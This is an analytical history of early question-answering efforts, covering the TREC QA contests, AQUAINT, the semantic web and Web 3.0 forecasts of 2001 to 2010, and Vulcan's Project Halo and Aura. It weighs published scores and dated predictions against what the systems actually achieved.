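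Three years later, Voorhees wrote in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that the contest had not yet successfully incorporated context.

The main task in 2003 combined factoid questions with lists and definitions, according to NIST's *Overview* for that year. Entrants had to answer questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?", but they did not have to justify their answers. Even definitions were hard to grade. Voorhees reports that, with 50 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 before NIST could be 95% confident that one was really better. Few of the entries differed by that much. If the judges could not reliably rank short definitions, they could not have ranked forecasts of interest rates either, so the difficulty of grading contributed to the delay along with the limits of the systems.

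The 2004 contest grouped its questions into 65 series, each about one person, organisation or thing. The questions in a series on Franz Kafka covered where and when he was born, his ethnic background and the books he wrote, followed by a request for any other interesting facts. Such series provided a limited version of the context planned for 2002, since a system had to identify whom "he" referred to. The final request was the nearest thing to the summaries planned for 2004, but a system could answer it with a list of unconnected extracts.

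Amtrak was one of the 65 subjects, but the rules allowed only factoid questions, lists and requests for other facts, which excluded questions such as whether to privatise it. The instructions for judges also mentioned the Taj Mahal. The roadmap had called for programs to explain that the name could mean the monument or the casino. NIST instead told judges to assume it meant the famous monument and to mark answers about the casino wrong.

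The roadmap's eventual intended user was a professional analyst, but Voorhees describes the questioner in 2003 and 2004 as an "average" reader of American newspapers who wants to know more about something in the news. NIST's assessors wrote questions they themselves wanted to ask, but the organisers removed many of them, often because the document collection didn't contain an answer.

The roadmap planned expert-level questions for 2005, but that year's main task was "essentially the same" as in 2004, according to NIST's *TREC 2005 Question Answering Track Guidelines*, though its subjects could now include events. Voorhees and Dang's *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* also lists a task on relationships, which was the closest that year came to questions for analysts.

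### The scores, up to 2007

The 2004 results come from Voorhees, and the 2007 results come from *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track* by Dang, Kelly and Lin. List scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system finds more of the right items and includes fewer wrong ones.

| | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Best team, factoid questions | 77.0% | 70.6% |
| Second-best team, factoid questions | 64.3% | 49.4% |
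| Tenth-best team, factoid questions | 21.3% | 20.6% |
| Best list score | 0.622 | 0.479 |

The contest had changed by 2007, so the lower scores that year don't show that the systems had got worse. NIST had added blogs to the news stories, and it now counted a factoid answer only if the collection contained no better answer that contradicted it. Still, Dang and colleagues report that the best scores on questions like "Who founded the House of Chanel?" had generally fallen each year after 2004 before rising in 2007.

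The gap between teams is more damaging to the roadmap. In 2004 only three teams got more than 35% of the factoid questions right. Nearly all the others would have fallen behind if the contest had moved on to written explanations and expert reasoning, so there was a good case for using the permission to scale back.

The relationship questions of 2006 and 2007 were closer to the original ambition. They grew out of a pilot study that AQUAINT funded, and each followed one of five templates and came with a paragraph on what the analyst wanted to know. One question was what evidence there was that drugs moved from Mexico to the United States, and how well the authorities had done at stopping them. Another template covered the position of a person or group on an issue, much like the roadmap's question about the Danes and the euro.

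However, the grading was much less demanding than the roadmap's description of an expert answer. Assessors listed the relevant facts and checked how many appeared in each response, with a penalty for length. A program could therefore do well by copying the right sentences, without reaching a conclusion or comparing the evidence on each side.

For comparison, the organisers fed each question to an ordinary search engine, took the top 20 documents and returned sentences that shared at least one significant word with the question. This crude method scored 0.327 in 2007. The best fully automatic entry scored 0.388, and the best entry with manual help scored 0.503. Dang and colleagues found it encouraging that most systems beat the crude method, because most had not done so the year before.

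Entrants could also let an assessor use their system for five minutes per question and then submit a revised answer. The revised entry scored lower than the original in six of the twelve pairs. Some of this was probably due to faulty connections and to the design of the task, since the assessors had already researched the subjects and were not typical users. Even so, the results fell short of the roadmap, which had scheduled advanced dialogue between user and program for 2005, two years earlier.

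### What AQUAINT delivered

AQUAINT ran from 2001 to 2008. *Towards the Open Advancement of Question Answering Systems* (Ferrucci, Nyberg and colleagues, 2009), the report of a February 2008 workshop, is the best account of its results here. According to the report, several teams had given the sponsor complete working systems, and some of these were in use and could exchange data over a network. The report does not cover how many analysts used the systems, what they used them for, or whether the systems helped. NIST ran its contests on collections of news stories named after the programme.

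Mature systems tuned to TREC's factoid questions got about 70% right with their first answer, according to Ferrucci and colleagues. That agrees with the winning score in 2007, but the runner-up that year was more than 20 points behind, so the figure describes the top of the field rather than a typical system.

Performance tended to fall sharply when a contest introduced a new subject or type of question. Ferrucci and colleagues suspected that teams had fitted their systems too closely to each year's task, so higher scores did not mean more general ability. The roadmap's main assumption was that each of its five yearly steps would build on the one before, which would not hold if teams had to rebuild their systems for every new task.

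The report gives no figures for the fall, and its participants had reason to stress what was still missing, because they wanted sponsors to fund new research programmes. But an earlier attempt to copy a successful system supports their complaint that published papers were too vague for anyone to check the results. InsightSoft-M scored 67.6 at TREC-10 with a system that its paper described in terms of patterns of words around an answer. Hermjakob (2002), in *Open Questions Regarding Precision of the Insight Q&A System*, rebuilt part of it but could not tell how it had ranked the possible answers so accurately, since simple patterns alone did not seem to be enough.

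Ferrucci and colleagues also criticised the roadmap directly, for planning a series of evaluations without working out how to measure the more detailed kinds of answer. Two of these critics, John Prager of IBM and Tomek Strzalkowski of the University at Albany, had co-written the roadmap. The workshop proposed shared software and a varied set of test problems rather than "another general, all-encompassing road map". IBM was already trying this approach in the work that led to Watson.

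## The semantic web and Web 3.0: forecasts of 2001 to 2010

The semantic web was a plan for everyone who runs a website to share the work of supplying what programs need to know, which Cyc had relied on one team to type in. Alongside the pages that people read, publishers would put out data in formats whose meaning programs could process, so that any program could combine facts from different sites. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had promoted the idea since the late 1990s. In 2001 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, made it an official project.

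By 2006 the plan was known as Web 3.0. In the *New York Times* article that Agosti copied, the reporter John Markoff gave the example of someone who wants "a warm place to vacation" on a budget of $3,000 and adds, "Oh, and I have an 11-year-old child." With the search engines of the day, this meant hours of going through lists of flights, hotels and rental cars. Under Web 3.0 the same request would ideally produce a complete package, planned as carefully as a human travel agent would plan it. Markoff called such a system the "Holy Grail" for semantic web developers, and wrote that the wider effort might even lead to systems that "reason in a human fashion".

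### How the scheme would plan the holiday

W3C finished the basic format, the Resource Description Framework (RDF), in 1999. It breaks all data into statements with a subject, a relation and an object. For an imaginary resort, three publishers who have never heard of each other might put out these:

| Publisher | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Hotel Sol | is in | Port Azul |
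| Hotel | Hotel Sol | charges per night for a family room | $180 |
| Weather service | Port Azul | has an average April high of | 27°C |
| Airline | Flight 12 | flies to | Port Azul |
| Airline | Flight 12 | has an adult return fare of | $420 |
| Airline | Flight 12 | has a child return fare of | $310 |

Real RDF data uses a web address in place of each name. If all three publishers use the same address for Port Azul, a program can identify the warm town, the hotel's town and the airline's destination as the same place.

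Publishers also describe the same thing in different words. An airline may sell "child" fares while a hotel has rates for "juniors". A shared ontology can connect such terms. Technology Review (2007) gives the example of "post code" and "zip code". In *The Semantic Web Vision*, Cardoso (2007) describes a programmer looking for pages on imperative programming languages. One site labels its content only as "Ada". A keyword search would miss this page, but the ontology lists Ada as an imperative language, so the program returns it.

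The program then searches the combined data for every set of hotel, place and flight in which the hotel is in the place, the flight goes there, the April high is at least 25°C and the total price is at most $3,000. For one parent and a child staying seven nights, Hotel Sol costs $1,260 and the flights cost $730, for a total of $1,990. A second parent brings the total to $2,410, so the trip meets the conditions with either one parent or two.

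A program can use rules to derive statements that nobody published. Suppose Hotel Sol states that its children's club takes guests aged 4 to 12. Given the rule that a club takes any guest whose age is within its range, the program concludes that the club takes an eleven-year-old.

So far this is the same kind of reasoning as in Cyc, applied to data from strangers. But somebody had to decide that "warm" means 25°C, and the request doesn't give the month, the length of the stay, the departure city or the number of adults. A travel agent would ask about these details, and would also have an opinion on whether an eleven-year-old wants to spend a week in a club with four-year-olds and whether this family would put up with a two-hour bus ride to save $200. The query might return sixty packages that all meet the conditions. A program can rank them by a score, but the score needs to include how many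 dollars a shorter bus ride is worth to this family, which isn't in anybody's data. The semantic web therefore covered the lookups in the holiday question but not the open question that remained after them. It also couldn't turn the English sentence into a query, a problem that search companies such as Powerset worked on (see the later section on them).

Markoff's article also describes a different way to choose a hotel. Opine, a program from the University of Washington, extracted opinions from online reviews and ranked them, so that, in the words of project leader Oren Etzioni, "spotless is better than clean". This gets closer to what a travel agent knows. But Opine drew on ordinary text that people had written for each other, so hotels did not need to publish formal data.

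### The 2001 article

The best-known account of the semantic web is a 2001 *Scientific American* article by Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila. *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reproduces its opening story. A woman needs a series of physical therapy sessions, and her children, Pete and Lucy, have to drive her. Lucy's software agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, looks up therapists within 20 miles who are covered by her insurance and rated very good or excellent by trusted services, and compares their free appointments with the family's calendars. Pete rejects the first plan because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. He tells his own agent to search again with stricter conditions, and it finds a closer clinic.

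The agents here only look up, filter and match information. Pete decides what is wrong with the plan, as Licklider's reader would have done. The story makes an ambitious forecast of how many businesses would publish compatible data, but quite a modest one of what a machine would work out for itself.

Of the four elements of a checkable forecast, the 2001 article has a fairly clear capability but no date, test or judge. It refers only to the near future. Berners-Lee's 1999 book also gave no date, stating that the semantic web "has yet to emerge, but when it does", machines talking to machines would handle much of trade, bureaucracy and daily life. Markoff gave no date either. He reported a "vigorous debate" over how soon such systems would give meaningful answers, and wrote that complete artificial intelligence was unlikely "any time soon, if ever".

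### The forecasts with dates

Forecasters gave dates from 2007 onwards. The market research firm Gartner published a ten-year outlook in May 2007, which Frank van Harmelen, a Dutch semantic web researcher, quotes in *An interview with Frank van Harmelen* in ERCIM News. Nova Spivack, the founder of a start-up called Radar Networks, gave several dates in an interview with VentureBeat in late 2007, when the company launched its first product, Twine. Twine collected and organised documents and web pages for professionals. Jorge Cardoso, of the University of Madeira, gave a date in the abstract of his survey of people in the field. The Pew Research Center and Elon University then asked 895 internet experts and users about the year 2020.

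| Forecaster | Wording | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May 2007 | "During the next ten years", web technologies will "improve the ability to embed semantic structures in documents" | 2017 |
| Cardoso, 2007 | "mainstream adoption is still five to ten years away" | 2012 to 2017 |
| Spivack, 2007 | "In about five years, it'll be in everything" | about 2012 |
| Spivack, 2007 | "Web 3.0 will be 2010 to 2020" | 2020 |
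| Spivack, 2007 | all human knowledge online in machine-readable form in "maybe 20 years, at most" | about 2027 |
| 41% of the Pew and Elon respondents, 2010 | "achieved to a significant degree" | 2020 |

The prediction that the semantic web would become mainstream in "five to ten years" was Cardoso's own estimate, given in a sentence explaining why his survey was needed. He collected 627 responses between December 2006 and January 2007, mostly through semantic web mailing lists, and two thirds came from academics. None of his fourteen questions asked when the semantic web would become mainstream, and the only one about timing asked when the respondent's own organisation would put an ontology-based system into use. About 72% answered that it already had or would within two years, and 28% had no plans. However, InformationWeek's *Semantic Web Visions* listed the five-to-ten-year estimate among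 his findings, straight after mentioning the 600 researchers, so readers could easily take it for their collective opinion.

For *Near-Term Prospects for Semantic Technologies*, published in the research magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in early 2008, Benjamins (2008) asked experts from universities, venture capital firms and technology companies what the technology would soon accomplish. He named no year in his summary of the question. He did write that where to see the results of all the investment had become a major topic of discussion, which suggests that the results were not obvious.

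The Pew and Elon survey came closest to a proper forecast, because it fixed the year, 2020, and offered two opposite outcomes. In the first, Berners-Lee's semantic web would have been largely achieved and have "clearly made a difference" to average users. In the second, it would "not be as fully effective as its creators hoped" and average users would hardly have noticed. Of all respondents, 47% chose the second outcome, 41% chose the first, and 12% did not choose. Among the 371 people who had regularly taken part in earlier rounds, 52% chose the second and 38% the first.

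Each option combined two claims, so neither suited a respondent who expected the technology to spread without anyone noticing. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, answered, "Yes, but we won't call it that", and added that no one would notice. The pessimistic option was also easier to satisfy, since few technologies are as fully effective as their creators hoped. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe only these 895 people. Anderson and Rainie acknowledge this, and they were more interested in the written explanations than in the votes.

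### Linked data, or machines that reason

Most of these people were not forecasting a machine that answers like an expert. Van Harmelen called it a "widespread misconception" that the semantic web was artificial intelligence "all over again". He said the two shared tools, such as ontologies and logic, but the semantic web had the much more modest goal of making separate sets of data work together. He cited a July 2006 talk by Berners-Lee about this confusion. In *Toward a New Generation of Semantic Web Applications*, d'Aquin, Motta and colleagues (2008) repeated that "the Semantic Web isn't AI".

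Not everyone accepted this. Wilks (2008), in *The Semantic Web*, distinguishes three views of the semantic web, one of which is that it was basically a new name for AI's old task of representing knowledge, with all the old problems. That view has some merit, since the data, ontology and rules in the holiday example amount to a knowledge base, whoever publishes them. Despite their denial, D'Aquin and colleagues also hoped that data on such a scale would relieve the shortage of knowledge that had held back expert systems, and that intelligent behaviour would then be "a side effect of scale".

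Spivack separated the two ambitions more clearly than most. He told Technology Review that a "World Wide Database" would come first, "with no AI involved", followed by an intelligent web with software that processes information more cleverly. But his dates for Web 3.0 do not separate the two, because he used the term to mean a convergence of statistics, linguistics, open data, computer intelligence and material from users. Gartner's outlook also mixes them, starting with labels in documents and ending with systems that "infer meaning without human intervention".

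The people who did promise answers were mostly enthusiasts who weren't directly involved in the standards work. Mark Greaves, who had overseen semantic web research at the US defence research agency DARPA, spoke in 2007 of building "a digital Aristotle", a system that can answer questions. (His next project, Halo, is covered in the next section.) In the Pew and Elon survey, William Luciw, a Silicon Valley executive, wrote that people would soon be able to ask for the "best treatment for heart disease for 60-year-olds" and get "certifiably correct answers". Patrick Tucker, an editor at *The Futurist* magazine, expected that people would be talking aloud with computers that answer questions well before 2020.

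Luciw's example, unlike his "best flight to London", is an open question, because cardiologists weigh the type of disease, the patient's other illnesses and conflicting trials. Luciw proposed to answer it from statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Such statements can record what a trial found, but he does not explain in his comment how a program would decide which trial applies to the patient.

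### The reasons given for the dates

Spivack derived the decade for Web 3.0 by dividing the web's history into ten-year phases. Web 1.0 ran from 1990 to 2000 and Web 2.0 would run to about 2010, so Web 3.0 would take up the next ten years. The pattern has only two cases, one of them unfinished when he spoke, and the boundaries fall on round numbers. It doesn't explain why a phase should last ten years. James Danowski, a communication researcher who answered the Pew and Elon survey, reasoned similarly from thirty-year research cycles, which put the semantic web at around 2040.

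A better argument was that the core standards had been finished since early 2004. Eric Miller, who led W3C's project, had made a list of goals when he started in 2001. When he reviewed it in March 2006, he had met every goal except taking the technology mainstream. He told Technology Review, "It was no longer a matter of if but of when."

The semantic web needed finished standards, but standards don't give anyone a reason to use them. Mark Choate, a consultant, wrote a book proposal in 2003 announcing that the semantic web was about to become mainstream. No publisher took it, and in *Is the World Ready for the Semantic Web?* (Choate, 2008) he was relieved to have avoided the fate of other failed forecasters. In the Pew and Elon survey, the writer Doc Searls pointed out that more than eleven years after Berners-Lee's 1998 roadmap for the semantic web, there was still no use that made people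 need it. The original web had spread on very simple standards. Van Harmelen thought it naive to look for one decisive application, because the semantic web was infrastructure that would improve other products without users seeing it. That may be right, but it makes "mainstream adoption" hard to recognise, which weakens any forecast that sets a date for it.

Companies were also investing. Van Harmelen cited attendance at an industry conference in San Jose, which rose from 300 in 2005 to more than 700 in 2007. According to Cardoso, the phone company Vodafone used RDF to describe the ringtones, games and pictures on its website, after which customers needed half as many page views per download and revenue rose by 20%. These benefits were real, but they came from better labels. Dirk-Willem van Gulik, the chief technology officer of the internet television company Joost, told Technology Review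 that RDF solved meaningful problems cheaply and that the ontologies and the AI were "completely academic". The investment was therefore evidence for Spivack's World Wide Database but hardly any for his intelligent web. Cardoso's own figures support this. Most respondents' typical ontologies had fewer than 1,000 concepts, and he was surprised at how much smaller they were than research papers and conference talks had led him to expect.

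The amount of published data was growing too. In 2008 d'Aquin and colleagues counted millions of documents and billions of RDF statements, far more than any traditional knowledge base held. The data was published on the web so that other applications could use it, but most applications used only data they produced themselves. Looking back in 2019, Hogan describes in *The Semantic Web* how researchers persuaded many organisations to publish data on the implicit promise that applications would follow. Mostly they did not, and publishers lost interest. In 2013 about 29% of 427 known public services for querying such data were offline.

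The amount of data also gave little indication of its quality. Hogan had earlier found about 301,000 logical inconsistencies in a sample of four million RDF documents. Nearly all were values of the wrong type, but about 7,000 placed something in two categories that an ontology defines as incompatible. Although a person can usually read past a mistake, a program that draws conclusions in long chains may carry it through every later step.

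### Shirky's and Norvig's objections

In 2003, Clay Shirky, who wrote about the internet and taught at New York University, made the most quoted case against the plan. He called the semantic web "a machine for creating syllogisms", arguments in which two statements yield a third. He argued that syllogisms work poorly in practice because most of what people say cannot be recombined freely. The plan also required a shared view of the world, which takes more coordination than its supporters admitted.

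In Hogan's example, an ontology might reasonably state that every mayor is a person, but the town of Sunol, California, once elected a dog called Bosco as mayor. A program that combined the two statements would conclude that Bosco is a person. Cyc's rules had exceptions too, but its staff could at least agree on how to handle them. On the web, the people who wrote the rule about mayors may never have met the people who published the list of mayors.

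Supporters had a partial reply. Van Harmelen denied that everyone had to adopt a single ontology. Hogan argues more carefully that the semantic web benefits from agreement but doesn't require all of it. Groups can agree on what they need, and someone can link their vocabularies later. Medicine has a large shared vocabulary, SNOMED CT. This reply seems to me to answer the charge that the plan was impossible, but it means accepting substantial limits on the reasoning, since conclusions that depend on several ontologies are only as good as the links between them.

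Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and the co-author of a standard AI textbook, raised more practical objections after Berners-Lee's talk in July 2006. He said he was not against the semantic web, but that many website owners could not configure a server or write correct HTML, the much simpler language of ordinary pages, so they were unlikely to manage formal data. He added that market leaders had little reason to adopt a standard that helped their competitors, and that Google was already fighting people who tricked it into ranking their pages higher. Such deception would become easier when no human looked at the data. Berners-Lee replied that the semantic web would also record who had made a statement, so that a program could decide whether to trust it.

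That reply shifts the problem to deciding whom to trust. The other two problems Norvig raised turned out to be solvable, at least for simple data. Publishing software began adding the formal labels automatically, so site owners did not have to, and search companies, including Google, gave publishers a reason to include them.

### What existed by 2020

The reason was schema.org, a shared vocabulary for web pages that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched in 2011. A cookery site can use it to mark which number on a page is the rating and which is the cooking time. The search engine may then show a picture and the star rating next to the link, which attracts more clicks. Hogan cites a 2014 count of more than 700,000 websites with schema.org data. By September 2019, about 26.5% of all websites used JSON-LD, a simplified format that converts to RDF.

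Google's Knowledge Graph followed in 2012. It is a large store of facts about people, places and things, and Google shows some of them in a box beside its search results. Google built it partly on the database of Metaweb, a start-up it bought in 2010. Markoff had written in 2006 that Metaweb was not yet saying what it would sell. Bing, Amazon, LinkedIn, eBay and Airbnb also built knowledge graphs. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit as they do Wikipedia, started in 2012 too. In early 2018 its query service handled more than 3.8 million queries a day. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa drew on structured data of this kind.

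All of this is good for factoid questions. The mortgage borrower who asks for the central bank's current rate may well get it from such a store. For the holiday, schema.org could label a hotel's price and rating, and a travel site could filter on them, but the family still had to choose. I don't know of any semantic web system from that decade that attempted the judgement that Markoff's question required.

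The successes are also more centralised than the 2001 plan. Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila had imagined each doctor and clinic running its own site and agent. Instead, a few search companies control the schema.org vocabulary, Wikidata's editors work on one shared database, and Google owns its data store. Centralisation avoided much of the coordination that Shirky thought would take too much effort, and it gave somebody the power to reject the false data that worried Norvig.

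In May 2019 Hogan asked the semantic web's own mailing list whether the original vision had been realised, and most of the 113 respondents judged it mostly or completely unrealised. Few audiences would be more sympathetic to the technology, so this is strong evidence for the view of the 47% in the Pew and Elon survey. Even so, 76 of the respondents expected the technology to play a significant or key part in the future web.

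Cardoso did better if "mainstream adoption" means ordinary websites publishing some structured data, which happened at about the time he gave. It did not produce the machine-readable web he had in mind. Gartner was right that embedding such data in documents would get easier by 2017, but wrong about systems that would infer meaning from it unaided. Spivack's claim that semantic technology would be "in everything" by about 2012 was premature. His twenty-year forecast has about a year left. It is an odd one to judge because language models can now use ordinary text directly, which in a loose sense makes most written knowledge machine-readable. But he meant formal data together with "rules and axioms" for using it, and most human knowledge is far from being in that form.

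Another start-up, Evri, bought Twine's maker, Radar Networks, in 2010. Twine closed that year, at the start of the decade forecast to be that of Web 3.0.

A few respondents to the Pew and Elon survey predicted the method more accurately than any of the forecasters who gave dates. César Córcoles, who taught at the Open University of Catalonia, thought that by 2020 programs would get meaning mostly from data mining and other statistical techniques. Hal Eisen, an engineering manager at the search company Ask.com, gave no date but expected artificial intelligence to achieve "many if not all of the goals of the semantic web". He did not think the semantic web was the right way to make computers understand the internet.

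## Project Halo: science questions answered from encoded textbooks

Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen financed through his company Vulcan, aimed to build the "digital Aristotle" that Mark Greaves spoke of in 2007. The finished program was meant to contain a large part of the world's scientific knowledge, answer questions it had not been asked before, and explain its answers. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes two uses for it, as a tutor for students and as a research assistant for scientists.

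The semantic web depended on millions of publishers choosing to release formal data. Vulcan instead paid people to translate part of a textbook into a formal language, then tested the resulting program on that material. The test was modeled on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high school students take to earn college credit.

AP questions fall between factoid questions and open ones. Each has a right answer, but the textbook often doesn't contain it, so a program has to work it out from general laws. Unlike someone forecasting interest rates, the program doesn't have to choose between conflicting sources.

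### The chemistry trial

Vulcan first wanted to find out how good the existing technology was. It hired three teams: Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and a group led by the Californian research institute SRI International that included the University of Texas and Boeing. Each team had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. The trial began in October 2002, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, and Vulcan announced its completion in June 2003. Greaves dated it to 2004, the year the teams published their results.

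Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, describe the SRI group's work. Chemists condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page list of laws and terms, and knowledge engineers, who specialise in formal languages, encoded about 150 laws and 65 terms from it. One exam question was what happens when someone mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. The program reached its answer in four steps:

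1. Both chemicals are ionic compounds, which consist of a positive part and a negative part.
2. When two ionic compounds react, they swap partners, so the products are nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
3. According to a table in the textbook, nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water.
4. A product that does not dissolve is a precipitate, so nickel hydroxide will precipitate.

The program printed these steps in English as its explanation. An engineer had written the sentences beforehand, with gaps for the names of the chemicals, and attached them to the rules. This made the explanations readable, but the system didn't check that a sentence described what its rule did.

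The exam had 100 questions, many in several parts, and no team had seen them before finishing its program. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, so the programs did not have to read English. A panel checked the translations against the originals. Three chemistry professors then marked every answer and every explanation, giving the two equal weight.

| Team | Answers | Explanations |
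|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

The average hides a large difference between types of question. These are SRI's scores:

| Type of question | Answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70% | 51% |
| Detailed answer, often a calculation | 42% | 34% |
| Free-form | 35% | 22% |

The multiple-choice questions had five options each, so guessing would score about 20% on that part. The free-form questions were the closest to open ones. One was why pure water conducts electricity badly when tap water conducts it well. Another was how the subscript 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 in front of the formula. SRI's program stored the two kinds of number as separate concepts but had no method for comparing concepts, so it could not state the difference.

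Barker and colleagues equated 49% with an AP grade of 3 out of 5, which is enough for credit at many universities. Vulcan Inc. (2003) overstated the result in its press release, which called the trial a "convincing demonstration" that such systems could pass an AP chemistry exam. The 70 pages covered only part of the syllabus, Vulcan had commissioned its own questions, the graders took nothing off for wrong answers, and people had translated every question. It would be fairer to say that the programs could apply chemical laws in new combinations, which no extraction program of the time could do.

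Cycorp finished last, which is some evidence against Lenat's theory that general knowledge helps a program with any subject. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others, but the extra knowledge brought no measurable advantage. Cyc also tended to spell out every trivial step, and some of its explanations ran to more than sixteen pages. However, one short trial in chemistry is a weak test of common sense, and Cycorp lost some marks only because its program gave several letters in reply to multiple-choice questions.

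Many of SRI's mistakes came from the engineers who did the encoding. They had stated, for instance, that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (a broad class of acids), which chemists know to be false. They also assumed that a certain type of question would always be about chemicals in solution, but the exam included one about a chemical heated to 300°C. The encoding also cost about $10,000 a page. Vulcan decided that people who knew the science should do it instead.

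### Aura: students as encoders

The second phase began in January 2004. SRI, the University of Texas and Boeing built Aura, a program that let students of a science encode a textbook without learning a formal language. *Enabling Experts to Build Knowledge Bases from Science Textbooks* (Chaudhri, John and colleagues, 2007) gives Aura's near-term target as 50 pages of textbook in physics, chemistry and biology.

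An encoder, typically a graduate student, had 20 hours of training. To encode a paragraph about cells, she would underline the important words in an electronic copy of the textbook, and Aura would suggest matching concepts from a library. She then drew a diagram with labelled arrows between the concepts, showing for example that a cell has ribosomes as parts. Aura turned the diagram into rules such as "for every cell, there is a ribosome that is part of it". The encoder could also record that one fact implies another, for example that a cell with a nucleus is eukaryotic.

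Other people, with four hours of training, asked the questions. They had to write short sentences in a restricted English with a limited vocabulary and no words of uncertainty. Gunning and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about whether a cell is probably eukaryotic, plant, prokaryotic or bacterial, given that it has a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole under an electron microscope. The questioner leaves out the microscope and the word "probably", states which parts the cell has, and enters a separate question for each of the four options.

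Aura correctly replied that the cell is eukaryotic, using the rule about the nucleus. But plant cells are eukaryotic too, and the exam's best answer is surely "plant cell", since a cell wall and a large central vacuole are typical of plants. Because the question was split into four, the user, rather than Aura, had to choose between two true answers.

Aura's designers decided against having the program read the textbook itself because they did not expect any automatic method to come close to the accuracy they needed.

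### The alien and the rock

Greaves, who had joined Vulcan in 2005, explained the need for rephrasing in a November 2008 interview with Xconomy, *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*. He gave the example of a physics question that asks students how long a rock takes to reach the ground when an alien drops it from the top of a 100-foot wall.

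The physics is easy. A rock that starts at rest falls a distance *h* in time *t*, where *h* = ½*gt*² and *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared. Since 100 feet is about 30.5 metres, *t* is the square root of 2 × 30.5 / 9.8, or about 2.5 seconds. Aura's physics encoders had entered this equation under a concept called "free fall". But Greaves said that the alien would throw the program off course.

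An extraction program can ignore a word it does not recognise, because it only looks for a passage that resembles the question. Aura had to turn the question into a complete set of formal statements, each built from concepts in its knowledge base. A knowledge base for mechanics would not normally include aliens. Even if somebody added them, the program would still need the information that the height of the wall affects the answer and who drops the rock does not. Pupils learn this by dropping things rather than by reading textbooks.

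Skipping unknown words would be a poor solution. If the rock falls "on the Moon" and the program leaves that phrase out because its knowledge base doesn't cover the Moon, it will answer 2.5 seconds instead of about 6. Aura did drop some descriptive words that its knowledge base didn't cover, such as "central" in "large central vacuole", but a program can't determine which details are safe to ignore without information about what they mean.

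So a trained student removed the alien first. On the pattern of Aura's published examples, the result would look something like this:

- A rock is falling.
- The initial speed of the rock is 0 m/s.
- The distance of the fall is 30.5 m.
- What is the duration of the fall?

The original question does not mention an initial speed. The student knows that "drops" means the rock starts at rest and that physics teachers usually want her to ignore air resistance. By the time Aura receives the question, someone has already applied the common sense that Lenat's team was trying to write down. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the user for this and that newcomers found it hardest in physics.

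### The scores, and which questions they cover

Twelve students took part in the 2006 experiment, and Aura answered about 40% of the AP questions correctly, according to Xconomy. Greaves's new goal was 75%. He also said Vulcan's contractors had reduced the cost of encoding to $100 a page, "with an increase in performance". The published scores hardly support the claim of better performance. The three teams in the chemistry trial had scored 49%, 44% and 37%, about the same as Aura in 2006, although the 2006 exam also covered biology and physics.

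Vulcan hired an outside firm, BBN, to design and run the next evaluation in 2008 and 2009. Licklider had directed his study of future libraries at BBN. Experienced AP teachers wrote new questions, and other AP teachers graded the answers. To compare groups of users, BBN and SRI needed questions that Aura had some chance of answering, so they also picked 50 of the new questions in each subject that best suited its methods of reasoning. The table gives the results for knowledge bases built by the most experienced encoders, who had worked with Aura's developers for many months.

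| Subject | Selected new questions | All new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | over 70% | 47% |
| Physics | about 70% or more | 36% in the chart, "more than 40 percent" in the text |
| Chemistry | 44% | 18% |

Gunning and colleagues warn that the selected questions do not indicate overall performance. But according to a description of the project on RRID, a registry of research tools, the score rose from 40% in 2006 to 70% in 2008. The only results close to 70% were on questions that were selected or known in advance.

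The chemistry encoder had fitted the knowledge base too closely to a set of practice questions, much as TREC's entrants seem to have fitted their systems to each year's task. Aura also could not record the step-by-step procedures that some chemistry questions required.

Biology went much better. A newly trained encoder's knowledge base scored 21% on the selected questions after 120 hours of work and 60% after 300. SRI then had two engineers from an organisation in India learn the training course and teach it to three biologists there. As a team, the biologists built a knowledge base that scored 75% on all the new biology questions, so Aura reached Greaves's goal in one subject.

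That result covers 44 pages, or 23% of the AP biology syllabus. People still rephrased the questions, and in the main evaluation they knew the right answers while doing it. Gunning and colleagues therefore regard the scores from that evaluation as an upper limit on what ordinary users could expect. In one comparison, newcomers scored about 20 points higher than experts when putting questions to the same biology knowledge bases, apparently because some newcomers simplified a question until Aura could answer it without making all the inferences. The experimenters discounted the difference, but it shows how much a score could depend on who entered the questions.

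No experienced encoder got a knowledge base to score above 80%, even on questions available during encoding. Gunning and colleagues called this the "80 percent barrier" and concluded that breaking it would take new research into reasoning.

### What the price of a page can predict

Of all Halo's figures, the cost per page looks most like a trend from which someone could calculate a date. At the two prices Greaves gave, the bill would be:

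| | At $10,000 a page | At $100 a page |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 pages of the chemistry trial | $700,000 | $7,000 |
| A 1,000-page textbook | $10 million | $100,000 |
| A thousand such textbooks | $10 billion | $100 million |

Labour per page fell much less than the price. Barker and colleagues put SRI's work on the chemistry trial at 28 person-months, or about 67 hours per page. In the later evaluation, the experienced biologist spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours per page. That is about a fifth of the time, whereas the price fell to a hundredth, though the two jobs were in different sciences. At $100 a page, the biologist's work would pay about $7 an hour, which is very little for someone with a graduate degree. The newly trained encoder, who spent 120 hours on the same pages, would have earned about $37 an hour, but that encoder's knowledge base scored 21%.

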